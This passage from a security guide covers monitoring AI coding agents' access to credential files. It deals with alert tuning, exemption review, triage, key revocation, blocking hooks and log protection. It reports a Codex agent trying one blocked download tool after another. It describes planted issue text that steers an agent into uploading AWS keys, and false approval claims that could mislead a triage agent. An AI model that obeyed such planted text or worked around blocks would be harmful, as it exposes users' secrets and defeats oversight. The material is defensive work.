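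After all five steps, the imaginary company would have about 75 false alerts a month, or two or three a day, which one analyst could investigate. But only about one alert in 105 would be true, still far short of one in ten, and the company would miss more than a quarter of harmful reads. If harmful reads happened daily instead of monthly, between one in five and one in four alerts would be true.

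If the company instead counts every exposure of a key as an incident, nearly all of the 20 daily alerts for keys and cloud credentials opened by other programs are true, even without grouping or scoring. The team can also reduce these alerts by preventing exposures, for example by instructing agents to list AWS profiles with a command that doesn't print the keys.

If the company is willing to act on exposure alone, the calculation therefore supports a fixed alert for private keys and cloud credentials, but not for `.env` files. A company that cares only about theft needs evidence beyond a file read, such as an unusual upload or the use of a decoy credential.

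### Keeping exemptions under control

Exemptions can hide harmful reads as well as harmless ones, and they tend to outlast their original reason. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to the main public collection of Sigma rules and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique. They probably last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing.

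These figures come from an automated classifier. One author checked a sample by hand and confirmed about 83% of the additions the classifier had identified. The public Sigma rules may also differ from a company's private rules, but any company that imports them inherits their exclusions.

Some exclusions are much easier to abuse than others. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of the file-path exclusions simply by using a suitable file name. An exemption for any program named `aws` has this weakness, because a renamed copy of `cat` would satisfy it. The study suggests an order for reviewing exclusions, applied here to credential files:

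| Type of exclusion | Share in the study | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, and open to any program | 12.3% | Every program in Dana's home directory | Review first |
| One file name, open to any program | 50.5% | Any program named `aws` | Replace the name with a full, protected path |
| Broad, but requires administrator rights | 13.3% | Every program in `/usr/bin` | List the programs that need it |
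| One file, and requires administrator rights | 18.4% | `/usr/bin/ssh` reading `.ssh` | Keep |

The third type of exemption is riskier than it looks because `/usr/bin` includes `cat` on most Linux machines, so an agent could use the exemption without administrator rights.

The exclusion for `Local State` files in Elastic's prebuilt rule is also broad, because it covers any file with that name below the `AppData\Roaming` folder on Windows. The Opera browser normally keeps its `Local State` file there, and that file holds the key that protects saved passwords. The exclusion would therefore suppress an alert when an AI tool opened Opera's file.

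Every exemption should have an owner, an expiry date and a set of tests. The record could look like this:

```yaml
exemption: AWS command-line tool reads its own keys
program_path: /usr/local/aws-cli/aws
file_path: /Users/*/.aws/*
reason: The tool needs the keys to sign requests
owner: cloud-platform team
added: 2026-10-05
expires: 2027-01-05
tests:
  - action: aws sts get-caller-identity
    expected: no alert
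  - action: aws configure get aws_secret_access_key
    expected: alert from the rule for printing commands
  - action: a copy of cat named aws opens the credentials file
    expected: alert
```

The owner should be someone who would know if the reason no longer applied, such as the person who manages the tool. The alerts should return on the expiry date unless the owner renews the exemption, so that a forgotten exemption doesn't become permanent. The second and third tests check whether the exemption hides true cases. The team should run them with fake keys before adding or renewing an exemption, and again after any update that changes the tool's path.

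The monitor should still log exempted reads, without raising an alert, so that an analyst can search them if a key later turns out to be stolen.

Some noisy rules should keep firing without exemptions because the activity they detect is risky whoever starts it. Sophos distinguishes these from rules that need tuning for known, harmless agent behaviour. One rule that needed tuning was more than five years old and looked for a text-formatting trick that attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write commands with similar formatting, so Sophos made the rule more selective.

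By contrast, Sophos sees good reason to keep flagging programs that decrypt browser credentials or write to the startup folder, and agents that respond to blocked downloads by trying one download tool after another. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer with `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After several blocked attempts, it switched to `bitsadmin`, which attackers also misuse. The installer came from Python's official site, but the behaviour was the same as an attacker's.

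Whether to tune a rule that flags harmless access to credential files depends on whether it detects the risk itself or only a rough sign of it. A rule that flags a harmless test file because it is named `credentials` needs tuning, but one that flags `cat ~/.aws/credentials` should keep firing even when the user's request was innocent.

### Measuring precision and missed cases

To measure precision, analysts need more choices than "true" and "false" when they close an alert. These five labels would allow a team to calculate precision under either definition:

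- **Rule error:** the file held no secret, or the rule misidentified the program.
- **Permitted use:** the rule worked, but the secret stayed inside an approved tool.
- **Exposure:** the secret reached the model or another place where it didn't belong.
- **Theft or misuse:** someone took the secret or used it without permission.
- **Undecided:** the analyst couldn't tell, or nobody looked.

A separate label for uninvestigated alerts keeps the team from counting them as false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. If that rate rises after a new rule goes live, the team has more alerts than it can handle, whatever the measured precision.

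Precision also has to be measured over a long period. In the imaginary company, the reduced system produces an average of 0.72 true alerts a month, so about half of all months would have none even if everything worked as intended. A team that judged the rule by a single month could easily discard one that works.

Missed cases are harder to measure because they never reach an analyst. Analysts can check a random sample of the suppressed matches, but a small sample can leave many missed cases undetected. If an analyst checks 300 matches and finds nothing harmful, the team can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of suppressed matches are harmful. But the company suppresses more than 130,000 matches a month, so 1% would be over 1,300 harmful reads a month.

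A better method is to stage harmful reads and count how many the team catches. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to do this for a whole operations centre, by injecting synthetic attacks and evaluating how well analysts identify and investigate them. For credential files, the staged cases should use made-up keys and include the thefts that each reduction is most likely to hide:

- an agent sends the current project's `.env` file to an outside server
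- a program with the same name as an exempt tool opens a private key
- a theft occurs in a session whose earlier alert an analyst has closed
- an agent reads one key and triggers no other rule

The analysts shouldn't know in advance which alerts are staged, because the test should also show whether they still read the alerts they receive. Small tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the team catches 18 of 20 staged thefts, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

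The team also has to leave the staged cases out of its precision figure. In a month with 75 false alerts, counting 18 detected staged thefts would raise measured precision from about 1% to about 20%.

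## Responding to an alert: investigate, revoke or block

When a rule raises an alert because Dana's agent read `~/.aws/credentials`, an analyst has to find out whether the read did any harm and decide whether to disable the key in the meantime. The company also has to decide in advance whether its hooks should allow such a read.

### A triage order

Six questions are enough to settle most of these alerts. The table starts with the ones that take the least time. The field names in the first four rows come from Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code:

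| Question | Field | What the team needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool opened which file? | `tool_name`, with the path in `tool_input` or the command in `full_command` | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` |
| Did the contents reach the model? | `success` and `tool_result_size_bytes`, then the next `claude_code.api_request` event | Log export |
| What had the user asked for? | `prompt` in `claude_code.user_prompt` | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` |
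| What had the agent just read? | `tool_name` and `tool_input` in earlier results, sorted by `event.timestamp`, then `event.sequence` | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` |
| What left the machine? | Destinations in the sensor's network events, and `full_command` in later tool calls | An endpoint sensor |
| Did anyone use the key afterwards? | `userIdentity.accessKeyId`, `sourceIPAddress` and `eventTime` in CloudTrail | A table of key owners |

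An alert ends at the first row if `success` is `false` and `error_type` is `Error:ENOENT`, because the file didn't exist and the agent read nothing. If the operating system records `claude` opening the file but the agent's log has no matching tool call, Dana may have typed `@~/.aws/credentials` in her request. By default, Claude Code inserts the contents of a file mentioned this way directly into the prompt. Anthropic notes that no `PreToolUse` hook runs in this case, because there is no tool call.

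The size of the result helps show whether the model received the keys. A credentials file with one profile and a long-term key is about 116 bytes. If the agent ran `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and the result was about that size or larger, the output probably contained the key. The result of `wc -l` on the file would be much shorter, with only a line count and the file's path. If another `api_request` event with the same `prompt.id` follows the result, Claude Code has almost certainly sent the output to the model.

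A team that wants proof can set `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` to log the full text of each request. This also copies the key into the log, and Claude Code truncates the logged text at 60 KB by default, so the log of a long session may be missing the relevant part. For most alerts, the size and the next request are enough.

A read that fits the user's request may still be harmful, because planted text can steer an agent during a legitimate task. The analyst should check what the agent read just before it opened the file. The telemetry events identify the web page, issue or file but don't include its text, so the analyst can open the source to look for instructions aimed at an agent, and should save a copy in case the author edits it. The session transcript on Dana's laptop should contain the version that the agent received.

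Since version 2.1.301, the approval event has included `permission_mode`, so an analyst can tell whether Dana was running Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode when it opened the file.

Elastic's log of Cursor sessions leaves out prompts, so its analysts have to ask the developer or open the transcript to find out what the prompt was. Cursor's documentation lists two fields that help. `transcript_path` gives the transcript's location, and `generation_id` changes with every user message, so analysts can use it to group the tool calls that followed one request.

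To find out what left the machine, the analyst looks for connections and uploads that the agent's process tree made after the credential file was read. If the agent is Codex, its settings may narrow the search. OpenAI says Codex's default `workspace-write` sandbox keeps network access off unless the user enables it, so a `curl` command run inside the sandbox with that default should have failed. MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so the analyst needs to check their calls separately.

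The CloudTrail search can confirm a theft but can't rule one out, because a thief may wait before using the key. An empty result doesn't justify closing the alert if the key went to an unknown server.

The two requests from the deployment example would give these answers:

| Question | Monday's repair | Thursday's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and file | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` |
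| Reached the model | Yes | Yes |
| User's request | Repair the deployment script | Summarise open issues |
| Read just before | `deploy.sh` and an AWS error message | An issue with instructions for an agent |
| Left the machine | Nothing, apart from the request to the model | An upload to an unknown server |
| Key used afterwards | Only from Dana's usual address | Not yet |
| Response | Replace the key that day | Disable the key at once |

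### OpenAI's automated triage

Answering these questions by hand could take ten minutes or more per alert, and most of the work is looking things up. OpenAI uses an AI triage agent for this, which reads the Codex logs behind an endpoint alert and passes its analysis to the security team. The agent checks the request, tool calls, results and approvals, and whether the network proxy allowed or blocked a connection.

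These inputs cover everything in the table above except later use of a stolen key, which only the cloud provider can log. OpenAI's May 2026 post gives no results for the triage agent, not even the number of alerts it handled, so other companies can't tell from it whether to copy the approach.

An attacker could also mislead the triage agent, a risk that OpenAI doesn't discuss. The agent reads tool results, which may include the planted text that misled the coding agent, and an attacker could add a sentence to that text claiming that the security team had approved the read. It seems safer to let the triage agent collect the answers and rank the alerts, but have a person close any alert that involves a private key or cloud credential. A team could test its triage agent by staging thefts that include a false claim of approval.

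### When to revoke the key first

An investigation can take hours, whereas the attacker's agent in the intrusion Microsoft disclosed was pulling data within five minutes of starting its search. Disabling an AWS key takes one command:

```bash
aws iam update-access-key --user-name dana \
  --access-key-id AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE --status Inactive
```

An administrator can reverse this by setting the status back to `Active`, so a mistake costs only the work that stopped in the meantime. That makes it reasonable to act on fairly weak evidence. Disabling the key first is worthwhile when:

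```text
p × s × L > C

p = chance that someone has stolen the key
s = share of the loss that acting now would prevent
L = loss if the thief can use the key freely
C = cost of disabling a key that nobody stole
```

Suppose one alert in 105 is a real theft, as in the imaginary company after all its reductions. If a theft would cost $50,000 and acting at once would prevent half of that, disabling the key saves about $238 per alert on average. If disabling it costs Dana an hour of work, worth perhaps $100, the analyst should do so without waiting. But if production systems use the same key and the company would lose $5,000 while it was off, disabling it at once is worthwhile only if the chance of theft exceeds 20%. This is a good reason to give each developer and each system its own key.

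Few teams will do this calculation during an incident, so they need a simple rule. An analyst should disable the key before finishing the investigation if any of these is true:

- the agent or a program it started contacted an unfamiliar destination after the read
- the agent had just read text that contained instructions for it
- CloudTrail shows the key in use at an address that Dana doesn't recognise
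- the analyst can't rule out all of these within about 15 minutes

If only the model provider received the key, the team can usually replace it without stopping Dana's work. AWS allows two access keys per user, so she can create a new one, switch to it and then disable the old one.

The team should end the agent's session before putting a new key in `~/.aws/credentials`, because the agent may still be following the planted instructions and could read the new key. The analyst should also check which other credential files the agent opened in that session, since those secrets may need replacing. Disabling an AWS key may not be enough, because a thief can use the key to get temporary tokens that keep working after it is disabled. An administrator can block those tokens by attaching a policy to Dana's account that denies requests made with tokens issued before a given time.

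### The case for recording only

Revoking a key limits the damage after a read, but a hook could have prevented the read. Elastic was tempted to block actions but chose to approve them all so that monitoring wouldn't interrupt work. It argues that developers will uninstall an agent that slows them down. It hasn't ruled out adding targeted controls later.

The strongest reason for this choice is that a team can't know how often a rule will be wrong until it has a record of normal use. Elastic had no such record when it began. It later found from its log that agents opened `.env` files constantly, so an early rule against reading them would have interrupted developers all day. Blocking can also lead a developer to replace the monitored agent with one on a personal account, and the team can then no longer record that developer's tool calls.

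### The case for blocking

Recording tool calls can't prevent an exposure, because when an agent reads `~/.aws/credentials`, the key is usually sent to the model within seconds, long before an analyst opens the alert.

Prempti, an experimental project that the Falco team introduced in May 2026, can stop an agent from reading a credential file. According to CNCF, a hook intercepts each tool call before it runs and passes it to Falco, which checks it against a set of rules. The hook then returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" blocks it and tells the agent why, and "ask" lets the user decide. The default rules deny reads and writes in `~/.ssh/` and `~/.aws/`, as well as access to `.env` files and other cloud credentials. For other files outside the project folder, the rules record the access and ask the user.

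Blocking is less disruptive when the denial message includes an alternative. If an agent tries to read the AWS credentials file to find profile names, the message can point it to `aws configure list-profiles`, and the agent may finish the job without the user noticing the block. This works for keys because the agent rarely needs to see the secret itself, but it works less well for `.env` files, since the agent often needs the settings inside.

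CNCF doesn't report how often the default rules block harmless work, but the rule for `.env` files would often do so, judging by Elastic's log. The rule for `~/.ssh/` also seems too broad, because the folder contains low-value files such as `known_hosts`. Prempti supported only Claude Code at launch, with Codex planned. The Falco team describes Prempti as a complement to a sandbox, not a replacement, because a blocked agent may try another method.

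OpenAI blocks at the network instead. Its own policy for Codex lets the agent reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. On Thursday, that policy would have stopped `curl` from contacting the unknown server without approval, although the model would already have received the key. This suits a company that worries mainly about theft, but it wouldn't stop an upload to an attacker's account on an allowed service.

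### Verdicts in Claude Code and Cursor

Prempti builds on the verdicts that Claude Code's hooks support. A `PreToolUse` hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer", which postpones the call until someone resumes the session. If hooks return different verdicts, "deny" takes priority, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". If a hook returns nothing, Claude Code applies its usual permission rules. A hook that only records calls should return nothing, because returning "allow" could approve a call that Dana would otherwise have to confirm.

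In Cursor, a hook for shell commands or MCP calls can return "allow", "deny" or "ask". The `beforeReadFile` hook supports only "allow" and "deny", and the general `preToolUse` hook accepts "ask" but doesn't enforce it. A company therefore can't rely on either one to make developers confirm reads of `.env` files.

### Fail open or fail closed

Any hook can crash, time out or point to a missing script. When this happens, a hook that fails open lets the action proceed, while one that fails closed stops it.

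By default, Claude Code and Cursor fail open in most cases, letting a tool call through when the script that checks it fails. In Claude Code, a script blocks a call by returning "deny" or exiting with code 2. Exit code 1, which normally signals an error, generally lets the call through, as does a mistyped path to the script. A team could therefore believe for months that it was blocking reads of AWS keys when the script had never run. Setting `failClosed: true` in Cursor, or `"onFailure": "block"` in Claude Code 2.1.295 or later, changes this default.

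Failing open is the better choice for a hook that only records, because a lost log line does less harm than a stopped agent. Elastic once put its script in a folder whose name contained a space, and Cursor never ran it. With `failClosed` on, the same mistake could have blocked shell commands and file reads on every machine that received the script.

A hook that protects keys should fail closed, but only for the files it protects. In Claude Code, an `if` condition can limit it to one file:

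```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Read",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "if": "Read(~/.aws/credentials)",
        "command": "/usr/local/share/agent-hooks/protect-keys.sh",
        "timeout": 5,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The script has only to explain the refusal and exit with code 2:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
echo "This file holds access keys. For profile names, run: aws configure list-profiles" >&2
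exit 2
```

If the script goes missing, Claude Code still blocks reads of the credentials file, and the agent can open everything else. Shell commands need their own hook. Anthropic describes the `if` filter as best-effort and recommends its permission settings for a strict ban. A `Read` deny rule in those settings also covers files that the user mentions with `@`, and it doesn't depend on a script. Unlike the deny rule, the hook can send the agent a message about what to do instead, so a team may want both.

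CNCF's announcement doesn't explain what happens to a tool call if Prempti itself stops working. A team can find out by running `premptictl stop` and then having the agent try to read a dummy key. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, the built-in check, `premptictl health`, sends a test event and expects the verdict "allow", so it doesn't show that a denial works.

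### What a false positive costs

A false alert takes an analyst's time, but the team can postpone it, group it with related alerts or leave it unread if its score is low. A false block stops Dana in the middle of a task. She has to notice that the agent is stuck, work out why and either finish the step herself or get an exception. Grouping and ranking can't help, because the hook has to allow or block each call before it runs.

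The imaginary company with 1,100 machines shows how much this matters for different files. It had 20 harmless reads a day of keys and cloud credentials by programs other than their own tools, and 2,200 of `.env` files inside the current project. At four reads per session, that makes 150 and 16,500 sessions a month. Suppose also that:

- an analyst spends 10 minutes on each alert, with one alert per session
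- replacing an exposed key takes 20 minutes
- a block that the agent can't work around costs the developer 10 minutes
- this happens in one in five sessions for keys and one in two for `.env` files

| | Sessions a month | Cost of recording | Cost of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and cloud credentials | 150 | 75 hours, for alerts and new keys | 30 hours, for alerts and interruptions |
| `.env` files in the current project | 16,500 | None, because the team logs them without an alert | 1,375 hours of interruptions |

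Denying access to keys takes less staff time than recording it, because nobody has to replace a key that the agent never read. Denying would still take less time, at 50 hours, if every block interrupted a developer. If the company didn't replace keys that only the model provider had received, recording would take 25 hours and denying would take 30. The extra 5 hours seem worthwhile to prevent 150 exposures a month.

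Denying reads of `.env` files would take up eight or nine person-months of work. The company could use "ask" instead, but developers would see at least one prompt in each of 16,500 sessions and would probably learn to approve them without reading. Recording these reads and blocking only the ones outside the current project would avoid most of the interruptions.

The times and shares are guesses, but they affect the result for `.env` files less than the result for keys. Even if only one session in 50 led to an interruption, denying `.env` reads would take up 55 hours a month.

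### Starting in monitor mode

A team can replace these guesses with its own figures by running the rules without enforcing them. Prempti has a monitor mode for this, which checks every tool call and writes the same log as usual but allows the call. CNCF advises starting in this mode for a few sessions to see which files the agent opens, then adjusting the rules before turning on blocking. The user has to choose it, because Prempti enforces its rules by default:

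```bash
premptictl mode monitor      # record what the rules would have blocked
premptictl mode guardrails   # start blocking
```

A few sessions are enough to test some rules but not others. In the imaginary company, an average laptop has two harmless `.env` reads a day, so Dana would discover that problem almost immediately. Her agent would open a key without good reason only about once in 55 days, so the company would have to combine logs from many laptops over several weeks to test the rule for keys. Prempti keeps its logs on each machine unless someone forwards them, so the team should set up forwarding first.

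The team can then count the calls each rule would have denied and ask a few developers whether they needed the files. If most of the reads were unnecessary, the rule is ready to enforce, but if it would have stopped ordinary work, the team should keep logging those calls without blocking them or apply the rule to fewer files.

Monitor mode doesn't block access, so a longer trial leaves credentials exposed for longer. A company that already knows it doesn't want agents to read private keys could block this from the first day with a hook or permission rule, and use monitor mode for other credential files.

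Once blocking is on, the team should keep counting denied calls. When a hook blocks a call, Claude Code logs a `claude_code.tool_decision` event with `decision` set to `reject` and `source` set to `hook`. Cursor's `postToolUseFailure` hook reports a denied call with the failure type `permission_denied`. If denials rise suddenly after an agent update, the agent may have started opening files in a new way. If they drop to zero, the hook may have stopped running, which the team can check by having the agent try to read a dummy key.

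## Protecting the log and the people it records

An analyst can settle an alert much faster when the log includes Dana's request, the output of each command and the text her agent had just read, rather than only a file path. But that log also contains any passwords that passed through those commands and a minute-by-minute record of how Dana works, all of which is exposed to anyone who breaks into the SIEM.

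### How secrets get into the log

A secret can enter the log through a tool call's arguments, its result or the user's prompt. The arguments are the hardest to leave out because detection rules need them. Suppose Dana's agent tests a database connection:

```bash
PGPASSWORD=blue-heron-41 psql -h db.example.com -U shop -c "SELECT 1"
```

If a command contains a password, a `PreToolUse` hook records it. An endpoint sensor that collects command lines probably records it too, because the agent passes the whole command to a shell as an argument. File-writing tools have the same problem because their arguments include everything the agent writes, such as the contents of a new `.env` file.

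Tool call results contain secrets when a command prints them, as `cat ~/.aws/credentials` does. Debugging output that lists environment variables can also expose secrets, and is easier to overlook. Most detection rules for credential files don't check results, so a team loses little detection by leaving results out of the log.

Prompts contain secrets when a developer pastes in a key for the agent to use. According to Anthropic, turning on prompt logging in Claude Code also logs the model's replies unless `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` is set, because that variable defaults to the value of the prompt setting. A reply can repeat a key, so a team that wants to log only prompts should set the variable to `0`.

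### Secrets in saved commands

No one seems to have published counts of the secrets in companies' agent logs, but many copies of a file with similar contents, Claude Code's `.claude/settings.local.json`, have leaked. When a developer approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can save the exact command in this file, which is in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example of a saved `curl` command that includes an access token.

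In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of them held a total of 1,379 distinct real secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts.

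About 1% of the files held a secret. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier search by the security company Lakera, which found secrets in 33 of 428 copies of the settings file in published npm packages, or about one in 13. The rate for a company's log could be higher or lower. A hook records every command, not just those a developer has approved permanently, so a log has more chances to collect a password. But developers who publish their settings files may be less careful than most.

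Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that of 31,088 distinct credentials pushed to GitHub since January 2025, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets in its separate count worked. The monthly number of leaks GitGuardian found fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

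Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian disagrees, because in the about 3,000 cases it checked, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. If GitGuardian is right, the secrets came from commands that agents had asked to run, and a hook would log those same commands.

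### Dropping, masking and hashing

A team can drop the text that might contain a secret, mask the secret, or replace it with a keyed hash. The database command would then look like this, with an invented and shortened hash:

| Method | Stored command |
|---|---|
| Drop | `psql` |
| Mask | `PGPASSWORD=[masked] psql -h db.example.com -U shop -c "SELECT 1"` |
| Keyed hash | `PGPASSWORD=[5d0c…] psql -h db.example.com -U shop -c "SELECT 1"` |

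Dropping text is the most reliable method, but it also removes evidence. If the log contains only program names, no rule can distinguish `cat ~/.aws/credentials` from `cat README.md`. That would hide nearly every read by Codex, which normally reads files through the shell. A hook script can reduce the loss by saving any listed credential path and any network destination before it drops the rest of the command.

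Elastic keeps full command lines, so its log could still collect passwords. A team that copies its design should also check the original hook record in each log line, because it can include a command's output or a file's contents.

Masking keeps most of the evidence but depends on recognising the secret. Apiiro ran two popular secret scanners on its 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but both missed the same 215 files, or 19%. The real miss rate could be higher, because Apiiro can't count secrets it missed too, and a flagged file may contain a second secret the scanners didn't find.

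Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation. The scanners look for known key formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` or `sshpass -p` is often an ordinary word. A masking script for commands can instead look for the text that comes before the password:

```bash
sed -E \
  -e 's/(PGPASSWORD=)[^ ]+/\1[masked]/g' \
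  -e 's/(sshpass -p ?)[^ ]+/\1[masked]/g' \
  -e 's/(PRIVATE-TOKEN: )[^" ]+/\1[masked]/g'
```

The hook script should apply these patterns to the command before writing it into a JSON record, because replacing text in finished JSON can remove a character that the format needs. If a quoted password contains a space, the first pattern masks only the part before the space. A general pattern for `-p` would cover more programs, but it would also mask the port number in `ssh -p 2222`.

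Masked text doesn't show which secret a command contained, so if a database password turns up on a criminal forum, the team can't search the log for it. Storing a keyed hash of each secret makes that search possible. A hash function turns any text into a short value that is always the same for the same text, and the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it and compare hashes. A keyed hash, such as HMAC, also mixes in a secret key, so nobody can test guesses without that key.

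The key matters because many passwords are easy to guess. WorkOS's *One audit trail for every coding agent, and what it proves* (2026) describes a log that stores SHA-256 hashes of prompts, tool inputs and results, along with short previews of the prompts and commands. WorkOS, which sells login and audit software, doesn't mention a key for these hashes. A single graphics card can test billions of SHA-256 guesses a second, so an ordinary password inside an otherwise known command wouldn't stay hidden for long, though a random AWS key would. The previews can also expose passwords, because a password after `PGPASSWORD=` comes at the start of the command.

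A hash of a whole command can show only whether that exact command ran. To search for a password, the team has to find it in the command and hash it separately, so hashing misses the same secrets as masking. The team also has to keep the hash key off the laptops, where any developer could read it, so the hashing has to happen on a central collector that receives the secret in plain text.

Masking on the laptop is probably the better choice for most teams, because it also protects the local copy of the log. Elastic makes that file readable only by its owner, but Dana's agent runs under her account and can read it, as can malware. Apiiro advises treating agents' folders as places that hold secrets, like a `.env` file. The local log can hold secrets too, so it belongs on the list of credential files.

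### Protecting records from changes

An agent or a developer can edit a local log, so the simplest protection is to send each record off the machine quickly. If Dana's agent reads her AWS keys and edits the local log a minute later, the SIEM should already have the original record. The SIEM's copy proves what the laptop sent, though that record could itself be false.

The laptop also shouldn't be able to change records after sending them. WorkOS's API keys give full access to a customer's account, and WorkOS offers no key that can only add audit events. Its design therefore keeps the key on a proxy server. The laptop identifies itself with a device certificate, and the proxy looks up the laptop's owner, discards any identity the laptop supplied, and forwards the event. A compromised laptop can add a limited number of events under its owner's name, but it can't delete events or attribute them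 to a colleague. This design currently works only on Macs. On other systems, the plugins fall back to an API key or a command-line tool.

WorkOS notes that when the log records that someone deleted a file, the proxy has established which laptop sent the event, whose laptop it was, and when and from what address the event came, but not that the file ever existed. Signing the logging program wouldn't help, because a signed program will send whatever input it receives.

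Write-once storage protects the record from the company's own administrators. With Amazon's S3 Object Lock in compliance mode, for example, not even the account's root user can delete a stored file version before its retention period ends. But this also means nobody can remove a password that the masking missed. The team can only change the password, so it should mask records before they reach this storage.

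A hash chain makes changes detectable wherever the log is stored. Each record's hash is calculated from its own text and the previous hash, so changing one record also changes the hashes that follow. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the method. Give each record a number that represents its text, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the record's number and keep the last three digits:

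| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `deploy.sh` | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 538 | 7 × 412 + 538 = 3,422 | 422 |
| `curl` to an unknown server | 526 | 7 × 422 + 526 = 3,480 | 480 |

Suppose someone changes the second record to `cat README.md`, which has the number 731. Its hash becomes 615, and the third hash becomes 831 instead of 480. If they delete the second record, the last hash becomes 410. Either way, an analyst who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch. With this toy arithmetic, a forger could easily find another record with the right hash, but with SHA-256 that isn't feasible.

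Someone who controls the whole file can hide a change by replacing the old hashes with 615 and 831. They can also delete the last record, which leaves a valid chain that ends in 422. The team therefore has to store the latest hash, 480, somewhere that person can't reach. Even then, the chain proves only that the records haven't changed since the team stored that hash. It can't show that the agent ran `curl`, or that it ran nothing else.

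Building the chain on the laptop is also awkward because an agent can run several tool calls at once, and if two hook scripts read the same previous hash, the chain splits. Building it on the collector as records arrive is easier. That doesn't protect records while they are still on the laptop, but sending them promptly leaves only a few seconds to change them there.

### Machines that stop sending events

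None of these measures can protect a record that the laptop never sent. Elastic's check for machines that stay active after their events stop needs a better test of activity than whether the laptop is switched on, because Dana may not have used the agent that day.

An endpoint sensor gives a better test. If program starts and tool calls both carry the identifier of the agent's root process, this query finds agents that ran programs but reported nothing:

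```sql
SELECT p.host, p.agent_root, COUNT(*) AS programs_started
FROM process_events AS p
WHERE p.agent_root IS NOT NULL
  AND p.time BETWEEN NOW() - INTERVAL '24 hours'
                 AND NOW() - INTERVAL '10 minutes'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM agent_calls AS c
    WHERE c.host = p.host
      AND c.agent_root = p.agent_root)
GROUP BY p.host, p.agent_root
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 20;
```

The ten-minute gap allows for late events. The minimum of 20 programs leaves out sessions in which the agent started only a few helper programs of its own. Each team should adjust this minimum.

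WorkOS instead finds missing events by comparing the audit log with Anthropic's usage interface, which reports how many tokens, the units of text that models process, each person has used. If someone was billed for tokens but has no audit events, events must be missing. This check works on laptops without a sensor, but it can't detect use of a personal account that the company doesn't pay for. WorkOS notes that it also can't show whether a session that sent some events sent all of them. Looking for file reads that match no recorded tool call can reveal some of those missing events.

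When a machine stops sending logs, someone may have tampered with it, but the agent may also only need a restart, as in Elastic's rollout. The first response should therefore be to restart the agent and try a harmless tool call.

WorkOS would like model vendors to sign a receipt for each turn they serve, which the proxy could compare with what the laptop reported. No vendor offered this as of August 2026.

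### Who may read the log

Even if it contains no passwords, a log of tool calls can show when a developer using the agent starts work, how often their commands fail and which projects they neglect. A manager could easily use it to compare developers, a purpose unrelated to protecting credentials.

Elastic treats its hook logs as useful in aggregate but sensitive at the individual level. It uses field-level security, which restricts the fields a given role can see, to hide all `ai_hooks.*` fields from the general security roles. Only the small team that runs the system has full access.

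The configuration that Elastic published may still let restricted users read the original log lines. It reads each line from a field called `message` and writes the parsed values under `ai_hooks`. The role that Elastic shows excludes only `ai_hooks.*`, so the original line stays readable in `message` unless another step removes that field. A team that copies this setup should log in with an ordinary analyst's account and search for a known command to see whether it appears. The team should also check the account's other roles, because Elasticsearch combines the permissions from all of a user's roles, and a second role without the restriction would restore access.

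Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page that explained what it collected, who could search it and why. Elastic says staff asked about edge cases but didn't object to the idea, though staff may not object openly to their employer. New York State law requires employers to give written notice before they monitor employees' email or internet use, and German works councils have a say in systems that can monitor staff behaviour.

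Access rules should also cover which searches people can run. WorkOS demonstrates a chat console for its log by asking what a named colleague has been doing and who else has been active that day. Those are reasonable questions during an investigation, but a curious manager could use the same console to ask them. A company can require a case number for any search by name and keep a record of the searches.

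### Whether to keep prompts

Elastic, which doesn't keep prompts, argues that an incident responder ultimately needs a record of the agent's actions. This is convincing for Thursday's theft, where the upload to an unknown server is enough to justify disabling the key, but less so when an agent reads a credential file and uploads nothing. In that case, the user's request is often the quickest way to tell whether the agent was making a repair or following planted text.

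Prompts are also the most personal part of the record. Developers may tell an agent about a colleague's mistakes or ask it for help with a job application, and few of these prompts will be relevant to an alert.

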